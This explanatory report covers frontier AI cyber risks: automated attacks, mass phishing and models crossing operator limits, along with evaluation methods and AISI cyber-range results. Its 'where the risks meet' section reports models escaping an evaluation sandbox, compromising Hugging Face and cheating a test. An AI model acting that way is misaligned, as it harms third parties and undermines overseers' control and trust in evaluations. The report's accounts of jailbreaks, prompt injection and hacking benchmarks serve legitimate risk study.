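# Automated cyberattacks, phishing at scale and control bypass as risks of frontier AI models

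## What are the three risks, and what do the terms mean?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Their developers, several governments and independent testers examine them for three related risks. The first is that a model carries out cyberattacks or helps people carry them out faster. The second is phishing at scale. Phishing messages trick people into giving away access, data or money, and a model can tailor them to individual recipients so cheaply that criminals can send them in bulk. The third is what this report calls control bypass, in which a model that works on a computer with some independence may cross limits set by its developer or operator.

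### Frontier models, agents and scaffolds

Which models count as "frontier" changes as AI advances. *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), a UK government discussion paper for that year's AI Safety Summit, defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day. Its examples were the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (2026), guidance for people who defend networks, defines it as the most advanced models of AI software. Neither definition sets a fixed level of skill, so a finding about "frontier models" applies to the models of its date, and findings about hacking have become outdated quickly.

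Most frontier models are large language models. Developers first train them to predict the next word across millions or billions of documents, then train them further on selected examples that steer their behaviour. Some of this later training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. A model's safeguards include this refusal training, as well as filters, monitoring and rules about who gets access. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's filters and monitoring. People can also remove safeguards from the model itself, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence.

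A language model by itself only returns text. It becomes an agent when software lets it work in a loop, using tools such as a command line or a web browser until a task is done. This software, called a scaffold, prompts the model to make a plan and carry it out step by step, and supplies the tools, instructions and memory that each step needs. In 2023, the UK government observed that agents often got stuck in loops or failed at a crucial step. It also warned that a better scaffold can improve an agent's performance without any change to the model. An agent's test score therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold.

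### The course of an ordinary intrusion

Security specialists describe an attack on an organisation as a kill chain, the sequence of steps that an attacker must take from preparation to result. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists six steps in its account of the 2026 safety report, but MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, divides an attack into more steps. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) uses twelve of MITRE ATT&CK's categories, from reconnaissance to the remote control of captured machines.

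In a hypothetical attack, a criminal group wants a ransom from a mid-sized engineering firm. It starts with reconnaissance, reading the firm's website, job adverts and staff profiles to learn who pays the invoices and which software the firm runs. To gain first access, it sends an accounts clerk an email that seems to come from a supplier she knows. She follows the link and types her password into a fake login page. This is spear phishing, because the message uses facts about her. The same text sent unaltered to ten thousand addresses would be ordinary phishing. The group could also have got in with an exploit, which is code or a procedure that uses a flaw in a system to do what its owner does not allow. A flaw is a zero-day if the software's maker does not know of it and so has no fix.

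The attackers now have the rights of one clerk on one laptop, which let them do little. They raise their privileges, perhaps by finding an administrator's password left in a file. They use those rights to move from machine to machine (lateral movement) until they reach the file servers and the backups. Then they copy the customer data, encrypt the originals and demand a ransom. Throughout, they have to keep their access and evade the firm's defences, such as endpoint protection, the software that watches each machine for hostile activity.

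A model can help at nearly all of these points. Lukošiūtė and Swanda list researching victims, writing phishing messages, searching for flaws in code, developing malware and exploits, and moving laterally. Once inside, a model can also pick out the files worth stealing. They also point to the leaked playbook of Conti, a ransomware gang. Much of it consists of installing particular programs and running particular commands, which looks possible to automate.

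How much AI helps an attacker depends on which step was holding the attacker back. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by an association of leading developers, therefore advises companies to look for the bottlenecks in an attack and concentrate their safeguards there. The bottleneck may be something mundane. Lukošiūtė and Swanda suspected that writing emails had never been the main obstacle to phishing, because one count of attacks fell abruptly in 2023 when a provider of free domain names closed down. They acknowledged that criminals' slow adoption of AI could also explain the figures.

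### Uplift and autonomous attack

Developers' safety policies focus mostly on two cases, which the Frontier Model Forum labels "non-expert uplift" and "autonomous cyberattack". Uplift is how much more a human attacker can achieve with a model than without it. An autonomous attack is one in which the model chooses and carries out the steps itself, with little or no human direction. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, between a model that multiplies the force of a human adversary and one that acts as the primary operator from reconnaissance to the final objective.

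The attack on the engineering firm can illustrate both uplift and autonomy. Suppose that a beginner in the criminal group has the clerk's password but doesn't know what to do next. He asks a model how administrators' credentials are stored, runs the commands it suggests, pastes the error message back and tries again. The uplift is how much further he gets than he would have with a search engine and a weekend's work. Now suppose that he gives an agent the name of the firm and the sum he wants, and does nothing more. If the agent finds its own way to the file servers, the attack is autonomous. The firm may suffer the same loss in both cases, but autonomous attacks can reach more firms, because the beginner can attend to only a few intrusions at a time, whereas agents can work around the clock on many targets at once.

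Uplift also depends on who receives it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Carter Musheno's guide for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), explains this with a ladder and a gate. The ladder is the expertise, money, tools and access an actor already has, and the gate is the point at which a given harm becomes feasible for that actor. A model adds rungs to the ladder. The same rungs may be enough to get a trained criminal through the gate but leave a novice well short of it, so a claim of uplift means little unless it specifies the actor.

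A recent test provides direct evidence about autonomous attack but not about uplift, because it did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, published the results on 1 December 2026. The test used Zero Energy, a cyber range, which is a simulated network for safely trying attacks of many steps. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, were given an objective and no further guidance, and took control of the part of the network they were targeting in every completed run.

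The simulation also covers only part of the kill chain. A setup error started the models further inside the network than the testers intended, though without login credentials, and Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, rightly distinguishes breaking into a network from starting inside one. The range had no equivalent of the clerk and her email, and no defenders watching for intruders. Even so, the result makes an earlier judgement out of date. In February, the 2026 safety report concluded that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks without humans, according to TechInformed, but the newest models can now do so on a simulated network without live defenders.

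Some testers estimate uplift without involving a human attacker. Liu and colleagues do this with capture-the-flag tasks, which are self-contained hacking exercises that an agent solves by finding a hidden string. These tasks show which skills a model could offer an attacker, but not whether a person could use them successfully. Other testers express a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

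Developers have written both ideas into their policies as capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, set in advance, at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. Amazon's threshold, in the Frontier Model Forum's collection, refers to "material uplift" for a moderately skilled actor. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, reproduces a threshold that Google set in May 2024 for models that can automate opportunistic attacks on poorly secured organisations from start to finish.

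### Three senses of "control bypass"

The term "control bypass" has no settled meaning. In computer security, a "control" is a protective measure, such as a login check or a firewall, and bypassing it means getting past it. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) uses this sense when it discusses how quickly models can "bypass security controls" in realistic test networks. So does T-Mobile US's annual report, excerpted in *Unmitigated?*, which warns of AI tools made to "circumvent security controls". This report calls it security-control evasion. Attackers have many techniques for it, and the table in Lukošiūtė and Swanda has 457 under "defense evasion", more than under any other heading.

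People who work on model safeguards use "bypass" differently, to mean a person getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology used it this way in December 2025, when it wrote in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that every system tested remained "vulnerable to some form of bypass". A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help it is trained to refuse, and a universal jailbreak is one that works across a model's safety rules in general. In a related attack called prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in a web page or database that an agent will read, which turns the agent against its user.

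In the third sense, the only one used from here on, "control bypass" means that a model crosses limits its developer or operator has set on it. The limit may be an instruction to stay within certain machines, a permission, or a sandbox (an isolated environment that keeps a program away from everything else). The model doesn't need a hostile purpose, and CSIS points out that it may disobey rules in an attempt to be helpful. It doesn't always need hacking skill either, since an agent that has a password for one job and uses it for another has crossed a limit. Control bypass is much less serious than loss of control, a term that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves for scenarios in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

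The Zero Energy run helps distinguish these senses. The models took over a network that ran endpoint protection, so they had to deal with a target's defences. No jailbreak was needed, because the testers had disabled the models' safeguards. Attacking the network was the assigned task, so the run as a whole was not a case of control bypass. The setup error is harder to classify. The models used an entry point that AISI had left open by mistake, but they had not been told to avoid it.

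Press reports do not always keep these terms distinct. An interviewee in the Axios article called a model's attempts to escape its test environment "jailbreak attempts", though no user was trying to persuade the model to do anything. Control bypass also raises the question of propensity, which is how often a model does something it is able to do. A test that instructs a model to attack measures its ability but not its propensity.

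### Early statements, 2018 and 2023

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) covers two of the three risks, automated cyberattacks and phishing at scale. It describes a trade-off that attackers face between scale and effectiveness. Generic phishing seldom succeeds, so it is profitable only in large volumes. Spear phishing succeeds more often, but a skilled person has to choose the target, study her contacts and write a plausible message. The paper argues that AI systems can be both efficient, doing a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and scalable, doing it many more times if someone adds computing power or copies, so attackers would no longer face this trade-off. It expects mass spear phishing, including by people who do not speak their victims' language, and hacking software that adapts to what the target does. It does not cover control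 bypass because it considers only intended harm and leaves unintended harm to the separate literature on AI safety.

The UK government paper of October 2023 covered both kinds of harm in separate chapters. The misuse chapter described tailored phishing, models that advised attackers on technique, and frequent jailbreaks. It judged that the models of that year gave attackers limited help, because they often made things up or gave unhelpful answers, and that future systems might be able to carry out attacks autonomously. The chapter on loss of control said that people might hand over more and more decisions to AI systems, or that the systems themselves might act to reduce human control. It stressed that experts disagreed about how likely either was.

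### Where the risks meet

In practice the three risks overlap. Many intrusions begin with phishing, so cheaper and better phishing can help attackers reach the later stages of the kill chain even if models get no better at those stages. An agent that can raise its privileges and move through a network can use those skills equally well on systems outside its task.

The second connection was hypothetical until July 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had left their isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to CSIS's summary of OpenAI's preliminary account, the models went through several stages of an ordinary intrusion, including raising their privileges and moving across systems, to obtain the test solutions and cheat on the evaluation. People had set the models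 a hacking exercise but had not chosen Hugging Face as its target. Such an attack looks like any other intrusion to the victim, but the developer also has to explain why its own limits on the models did not hold.

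## How is a model's ability to attack computer systems tested?

Testers use six main kinds of test, from written questions to experiments with people. The more realistic tests give better evidence about real attacks but take longer to build and run, so testers have fewer of them. In spring 2026, AISI had only two cyber ranges, compared with dozens of capture-the-flag tasks.

### Six kinds of test

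Knowledge questions are the least realistic test. A multiple-choice question might ask which part of a Windows network issues login tickets. A computer can mark thousands of answers in minutes. A model that does badly probably lacks the background to plan an attack, but one that does well may still be unable to carry it out. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, also notes that it is hard to write questions that a model can't answer from memory.

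Capture-the-flag tasks, which Rodriguez and colleagues call the most common method, require the agent to exploit a flaw in a program or server. The tester sets up the flawed target and hides a string of text, the flag, where the agent can reach it by exploiting the flaw. Marking is simple because the agent either submits the right string or doesn't, so it can't pass by falsely claiming a break-in. But each task covers only a few skills, such as reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). The agent also knows that the target has a flaw, which a real attacker usually doesn't. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *PACEbench*, call this a "presumption of guilt".

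To test whether a model can write exploits, testers choose a real flaw from the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), install the unpatched software and ask the model for a working exploit. A model that succeeds could help attack real systems, since many organisations are slow to install fixes. However, someone has already found the flaw and may have published an exploit for it, so the test does not measure whether the model can find new flaws.

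To measure whether a model can discover unknown flaws, testers give the agent a current version of real software and ask it to find a weakness that nobody has reported. According to the Frontier Model Forum, nearly every developer treats the discovery of zero-day exploits as a major marker in its thresholds. Success is strong evidence of this ability, but scoring is difficult because experts have to confirm that each reported flaw is real and that an attacker could use it. Nobody knows how many flaws the software contains, so ten discoveries could also be most of them or a small fraction. If the agent finds nothing, testers can't tell whether the model is weak or the software is sound.

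In a cyber range, the agent has to link many steps across several machines. It must decide where to go next, keep track of passwords it found hours earlier and recover from dead ends. A range therefore tests planning and persistence as well as technical skill. How well the results apply to real networks depends on what the builders include, and the part they most often leave out is the defenders.

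Only a trial with people measures uplift directly. Suppose testers recruit 80 people of similar skill, give half of them a model and set everyone the same hacking task. Of the 40 people with the model, 20 succeed, compared with 12 of the 40 without it. The uplift is 20 percentage points, but a rough 95% interval runs from −1 to 41 points, so even a trial of this size can't rule out that the model made no difference. Trials are also slow, and a stronger model may be on sale before the results are ready. The volunteers also have less time and less money at stake than criminals might. Developers then have to decide whether the measured uplift is large enough to matter, but the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that they have no agreed definition of "significant" uplift.

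### A range evaluation, step by step

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a test of a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. The test included The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours.

The agent starts with access to the network, so the test leaves out the phishing email or other break-in that would come first in a real attack. Help Net Security reports that in Zero Energy, a later AISI range, the agent worked from a machine running Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with common hacking programs. The testers explicitly tell the model to attack, and the objective in The Last Ones is to take over the whole network.

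From there the agent works alone. AISI allowed it 100 million tokens per attempt, counting everything it read and wrote. Tokens are the word fragments in which a language model processes text. No model can process that much text at once, so in long runs the scaffold replaces older material with a summary. The agent also gets little feedback. In the AISI runs analysed in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), agents learned whether they had completed the task but not how far they had got.

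A model's output is partly random, so one attempt may fail where another succeeds. AISI made ten attempts with Mythos Preview and scored both the steps completed and the number of full completions. The model completed 22 of the 32 steps on average and all 32 in three attempts, so the seven unsuccessful attempts ended after about 18 steps on average.

The step count shows how far a model got, but it gives easy and hard steps the same value. Full completion is closer to what an attacker wants, but it gives no credit for a partial attack, even though a real intruder could steal valuable files halfway through. AISI points out that the range had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm, so a clumsy run could score as well as a stealthy one on either measure.

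### Success rates, repeated tries and cost

A model that succeeds in three of ten attempts has an estimated success rate of 30%, but ten attempts are too few to determine the true rate precisely. The exact 95% interval runs from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were at the lower end, three or more successes in ten would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper end, three or fewer would be equally rare. For a model that fails all ten attempts, the interval still extends to about 31%.

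An attacker may need to succeed only once. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, then the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If the chance of success on each try, p, is 30%, the chance that five independent tries all fail is 0.7^5, or about 17%, so the chance of at least one success is about 83%. Because p is uncertain, so is this result. The chance of at least one success is about 30% if p is 7%, and over 99% if p is 65%.

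This formula applies to repeated tries at one task, not to an average over many tasks. Suppose a model always solves three tasks out of ten and never solves the other seven. Its average success rate is 30%, but it still solves only three tasks if it gets five tries at each. The formula also assumes that a failed try has no consequences for the attacker, but on a defended network the first failure may alert someone.

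AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* discusses a measure that brings in money. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, proposed cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It depends on how long the testers let each attempt run. Take an invented case in which every attempt uses its full budget:

| Budget per attempt | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
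|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million tokens | $0.40 | 1% | $40 |
| 10 million tokens | $2 | 10% | $20 |
| 50 million tokens | $10 | 25% | $40 |

With the smallest budget, nearly every attempt stops too early, while with the largest, much of the money is spent on attempts that went wrong long before. AISI and Irregular found this pattern in their own tests on difficult tasks. An attacker who cares about cost would choose the middle budget, but a tester needs the largest to find out the most a model can do.

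### The time horizon

Success rates on different sets of tasks are hard to compare, because 60% on easy tasks may reflect less ability than 20% on hard ones. A time horizon puts all tasks on one scale, the time they take a skilled human. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains how this works for hacking. AISI timed experts on over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the others. It runs a model on all the tasks and fits a curve showing how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to a chosen success rate, and AISI mostly uses 80%.

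The curve is logistic, which means that it has an S shape, with near-certain success on very short tasks and near-certain failure on very long ones. A simple version is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b sets how steeply success falls. Suppose that a model makes 20 attempts at tasks of each of three lengths:

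| Human time | Successes in 20 attempts | Success rate | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16 | 80% | 4 to 1 |
| 1 hour | 10 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 4 hours | 4 | 20% | 1 to 4 |

The odds become four times worse whenever the task becomes four times longer, so b is 1. The model succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks, so h, the 50% horizon, is 60 minutes. The formula becomes p(t) = 60/(60 + t), with t in minutes, and it fits all three rows exactly. It predicts a 33% success rate on a two-hour task and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Someone who needed 99% reliability could trust this model only with tasks that take a human about 36 seconds or less.

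Real results scatter around the curve, so a computer looks for the curve that fits them best. AISI's *More compute, more capability* calls its method a "penalised" fit, which discourages extreme curves when data are scarce.

AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. This means that the model would succeed 80% of the time, within a fixed token budget, on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes and resemble those in AISI's set. The horizon is not a limit on how long the model can work. Human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty, since models fail at some tasks that take people little time and easily complete others that people find hard.

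The method stops working when the tasks are too easy. If the invented model had succeeded in all 60 attempts, its curve would never have fallen to 80%, and the horizon could have been anything above four hours. AISI ran into this problem in 2026. Only six of its tasks took eight hours or more, and the two newest models it tested solved nearly all of them. Without a low limit on tokens, AISI could no longer calculate a horizon for either model.

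### Safeguards, scaffolds and budgets

AISI disabled the models' safeguards for Zero Energy. If a model refuses a hacking task, a tester can't tell whether it could have done it. Liu, Huang and colleagues faced this problem in 2025, when one open-weight model solved none of their tasks and others solved very few. They listed safety training among the likely reasons, along with weaker skills and limited memory for long tasks. Attackers may also jailbreak a model or remove its safeguards, so developers need to know what it could do without them. Testing without safeguards gives a higher score than an ordinary user could get from the product. Separate tests measure whether the safeguards work and how often a model crosses limits without being told to attack.

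The scaffold can have a large effect on a model's score. Liu, Huang and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet in two scaffolds, their own and an existing one called CAI. Theirs divided the work into reconnaissance, analysis and exploitation, and gave the model professional security tools. The model scored 65% higher in their scaffold than in CAI, while using 28% more tokens. A low score may therefore mean that the testers built a poor scaffold, and a criminal group with a better one could do more with the same model.

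The token budget has a similar effect. AISI and Irregular found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain of that size takes twice as many extra tokens as the one before. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues tested ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens, so the models' scores are lower bounds.

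Longer tasks need more tokens, so a small token budget cuts them off first and shortens the measured time horizon. AISI reports that one recent model's 80% horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours when the budget was raised from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. For the strongest models, it rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. AISI had earlier said that the longest task in this set was 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure appears to be an extrapolation.

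Testers can also divide a budget in different ways, for example by using 50 million tokens for one long attempt or for five attempts of 10 million each. Five short attempts help when the outcome depends on luck, as the formula for repeated tries shows. They are useless when the task needs 30 million tokens of continuous work, because p, the chance of success on each attempt, is then zero. None of the models AISI tested completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. A comparison between two models is fair only if both had the same budget, divided in the same way.

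### Memorised flaws

Language models are trained on text from the public internet, which includes solutions to old capture-the-flag tasks and exploits for known flaws. A model trained on the solution to a test may pass by reproducing it. Its score then overstates how well it would do against something new, but is still relevant to attacks on unpatched systems, because known exploits still work on them.

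Testers can keep their tasks private to reduce the risk that a model saw the answers in training. Rodriguez and colleagues did this with 50 unpublished challenges from Pattern Labs, an outside company. Testers can also use flaws that became public only after the model's training data ended, although this protection is temporary because the next model may train on text about them. Suppose that a model exploits eight of ten flaws from before that date and four of ten from after it. The gap suggests that memory helped, although the newer flaws may simply be harder. The agent must also be unable to look up the answer during the test. According to Mathur, AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off.

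A model can still fail when it has access to a solution. In their 2026 tests, Liu and colleagues gave models either brief or detailed guidance on how to exploit known flaws. Detailed guidance generally helped, but some models succeeded with the brief version after failing with the detailed one. A remembered solution still has to work on the target machine, and a model may follow it too closely.

### Google DeepMind's framework

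Rodriguez and colleagues start from the economics of attacks, because a defender can't tell what to protect from a model's score on a set of hacking tasks alone. They argue that the main danger of frontier AI in this field is that steps that used to require a lot of time, money or skill could come to require far less. Finding a zero-day, for example, can take an expert months.

Their framework has four stages. First, they choose seven types of typical attack, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks, based on more than 12,000 cases in which people had tried to use AI in cyberattacks and on records of other incidents. Second, they use data from past breaches and estimates from experts to look for the steps in each attack that take the most resources. Third, they choose or build tests for those steps. The tests should measure the time a model takes compared with a human, its success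 rate, how much expertise its user still needs and how easily it can repeat the step on other targets. Finally, they combine the results into a score for how far the model reduces the resources needed for attacks.

Rodriguez and colleagues tried the framework on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of the 50 private challenges. The model passed 40% of the tests of operational security (avoiding detection and hiding who is responsible) but only about 6% of the tests of exploiting flaws. They concluded that testers had paid too little attention to evasion and to keeping access after a break-in. They also judged that the model could not give attackers breakthrough abilities.

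Those figures are now of historical interest, and the model had only 30 commands per challenge, very few by later standards. The focus on steps that take attackers a lot of resources has held up better. Help at a bottleneck matters more than help elsewhere, so two models with the same total score can pose different risks. Measurement is the weak point, because the main results for Gemini were still solve rates. Converting a solve rate into resources saved requires knowing what resources a human would need for the step, which Rodriguez and colleagues admit is subjective and depends on context.

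### PACEbench

PACEbench addresses the artificial simplicity of capture-the-flag tasks. Liu, Huang and colleagues designed it to include machines with and without vulnerabilities, attacks in several stages and working defences. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2026 risk report, by Liu and colleagues, uses a version with 32 environments in four groups. An agent passes an environment if it retrieves the flag in at least one of five attempts, and the final score is a weighted sum with a maximum of 1. The table shows the results for the two highest-scoring models.

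| Group | Environments | Weight | What the agent must do | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 17 | 0.2 | Exploit a known flaw on one machine | 0.590 | 0.410 |
| Blended | 7 | 0.3 | Find and exploit the flawed machines among several | 0.370 | 0.370 |
| Chained | 5 | 0.3 | Use one captured machine to reach the next | 0.133 | 0.067 |
| Defended | 3 | 0.2 | Exploit a flaw behind an up-to-date web application firewall, which filters out hostile requests | 0.333 | 0.333 |
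| Total | 32 | | | 0.335 | 0.280 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both did best on single flaws. Liu and colleagues found that some models could exploit a flaw when there was only one machine to attack, but when the same kind of flaw was among several possible targets, they got stuck investigating machines that had no flaw. No model completed the longest chain, which ran across two linked networks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro completed its early stages but failed to move from the first captured machine to the next. A test made up only of single flaws would have missed this difference. The pass mark is also generous because it allows five attempts. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once.

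The report is inconsistent about the defended group. According to its text, no model got past any of the firewalls, but its results table gives three models a score of 0.333, equivalent to one environment in three, and includes this in their totals. It is therefore unclear whether any model defeated a standard defence. Without the points for this group, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have about 0.27 and GPT-5.2 about 0.21, which still puts them first and second. In the chained group, five environments marked only as passed or failed should give multiples of 0.2, so the published scores of 0.067 and 0.133 probably include credit for partial success.

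Two features of the test may have lowered the scores. Liu and colleagues used CAI, the scaffold that had done worse in the 2025 comparison, though they added web-testing tools to it. They also stopped each attempt after 80 steps for single flaws and 150 for everything else. They concluded that agents could not carry out a complete attack chain, but this applies to models available by the end of January 2026, under those limits. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in spring 2026.

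## What have frontier models done in these tests?

In April 2026, the strongest model AISI had tested took over a small, weakly protected network in three of ten attempts. By December, two newer models had taken over a much better protected network in every run they completed. Both networks were simulations with nobody defending them, so the change is good evidence of growing technical skill but weaker evidence of how the models would fare against a company watching for attacks.

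### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI developed its first ranges with SpecterOps, a US security company. On *Cyber Ranges for AI*, SpecterOps' page advertising such networks to testers, AISI credits the company with designing and building those first ranges. Early in 2026, AISI tested seven language models on two ranges, but no model completed one of them, The Last Ones, until Claude Mythos Preview did in April.

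The Last Ones was an easy target, partly because its builders had planted a route to the objective for the model to find. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that the network also had no active defenders or defensive software. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had gained access to them. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks, and planned to build ranges to test this.

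In May, AISI published results for a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview. It completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten. Two sets of ten attempts are too small to establish that going from three completions to six reflects rapid progress. If the true success rate had stayed the same, a gap at least this large would appear about 37% of the time.

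The newer checkpoint completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. This is firmer evidence of progress, because no model had completed that range before. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical equipment in a plant. The attack has only seven steps, compared with 32 in The Last Ones, but models completed The Last Ones first, so the number of steps in a range is a poor guide to its difficulty.

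The two leading models scored similarly on capture-the-flag tasks. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on AISI's hardest set and Mythos Preview 68.6%. However, The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* gives Mythos Preview 73% on expert-level tasks. Its two reported scores differ by more than four points, so the gap of less than three points between the models means little. In one reverse-engineering task, GPT-5.5 needed 10 minutes and 22 seconds for work that AISI said could take a human expert about 12 hours. That is about 70 times faster, but one task does not establish a typical ratio.

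### Why the time horizon stopped working

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon of frontier models was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it shortened its estimate of the doubling time for the 80% horizon to 4.7 months. The new figure covered the period since late 2024, when reasoning models emerged. These models work through a problem step by step before they answer.

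The two rates soon give very different forecasts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. A year of growth from there would raise the horizon to about 45 minutes if it doubled every 8 months, or about 94 minutes if it doubled every 4.7 months.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did significantly better than even the faster trend predicted. According to Help Net Security, AISI did not know whether this was an isolated jump or part of a new, faster trend. METR, a nonprofit that tracks how well AI systems do software engineering, found a similar doubling time of roughly 4.2 months since late 2024. This agreement makes it less likely that the fast growth was specific to AISI's tasks. However, both groups measure difficulty by how long a task takes a human, so their results share the weaknesses of that method.

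Results from the two models could not settle the question, because both models solved nearly all of AISI's longest tasks even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI can calculate a horizon only by keeping that low limit, so the horizon measures what a model can do with fewer tokens than a well-funded attacker could use.

AISI found that raising the token limit also changed how fast progress appeared to be. The strongest models' 80% horizon was about three times that of another recent model with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and about three and a half times with 50 million. A doubling time is therefore meaningful only alongside the token limit used to measure it. AISI's published doubling times cover growth up to February 2026, and its tasks are too easy to extend them reliably to later models.

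### Zero Energy

AISI tried to make Zero Energy a test that would last. It again worked with SpecterOps, spending five months designing, building and securing the test. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organisations on defending their networks, helped review the test's security architecture.

The range simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Its network has three Active Directory forests: corporate, management, and research and development. Active Directory is the Microsoft system that controls who can log in to which Windows machines. A forest is a group of machines and accounts under its own administration, so an attacker who controls one forest does not automatically control another. According to Help Net Security, the company also has single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators' most sensitive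 work, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection.

The agent had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research domain. The proof of success was the hash (a scrambled form) of the password for that domain's built-in administrator account, like the hidden string in a capture-the-flag task.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the most important difference from The Last Ones, which is that the builders did not plant a route to the objective. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, relying on another site's summary, adds that the NCSC's review found no complete path. A failure would therefore have been hard to interpret.

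AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Two did so the first time AISI tested them.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
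| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Mathur reports that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence of a high success rate, but the exact 95% confidence interval still extends down to about 74%, or about 72% for eleven successes in eleven runs.

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took almost three times as long, though several headlines said that the model needed five hours. The median run used 73.1 million tokens, fewer than the 100 million that AISI had allowed for each attempt at The Last Ones. The costs are based on the public price of access to the model. They are close to the cost per success because no completed run failed.

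Pass-or-fail results on Zero Energy did not distinguish the two Astra models, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 64% less time and cost 61% less than GPT-6 Astra's. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about ten weeks after GPT-6 Astra.

How the models reached the objective may matter more than how often they did. According to the technical report quoted by Help Net Security, they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. They drew on knowledge of network protocols, operating system internals and cryptography. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. On a network where nobody has planted weaknesses, an agent that only recognises familiar ones would find little to exploit, but one that can investigate an unfamiliar system may find a weakness its owners do not know about.

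Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* concludes that the Astra models are far more capable than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. That may be true, but the comparison is indirect because AISI's published results for Mythos Preview come from The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, while its Zero Energy results cover only OpenAI models. AISI expects to test other developers' models. Until it does, Zero Energy results can show that OpenAI's models improved, but not how they compare with Anthropic's or Google's.

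### What made Zero Energy easier than a real network

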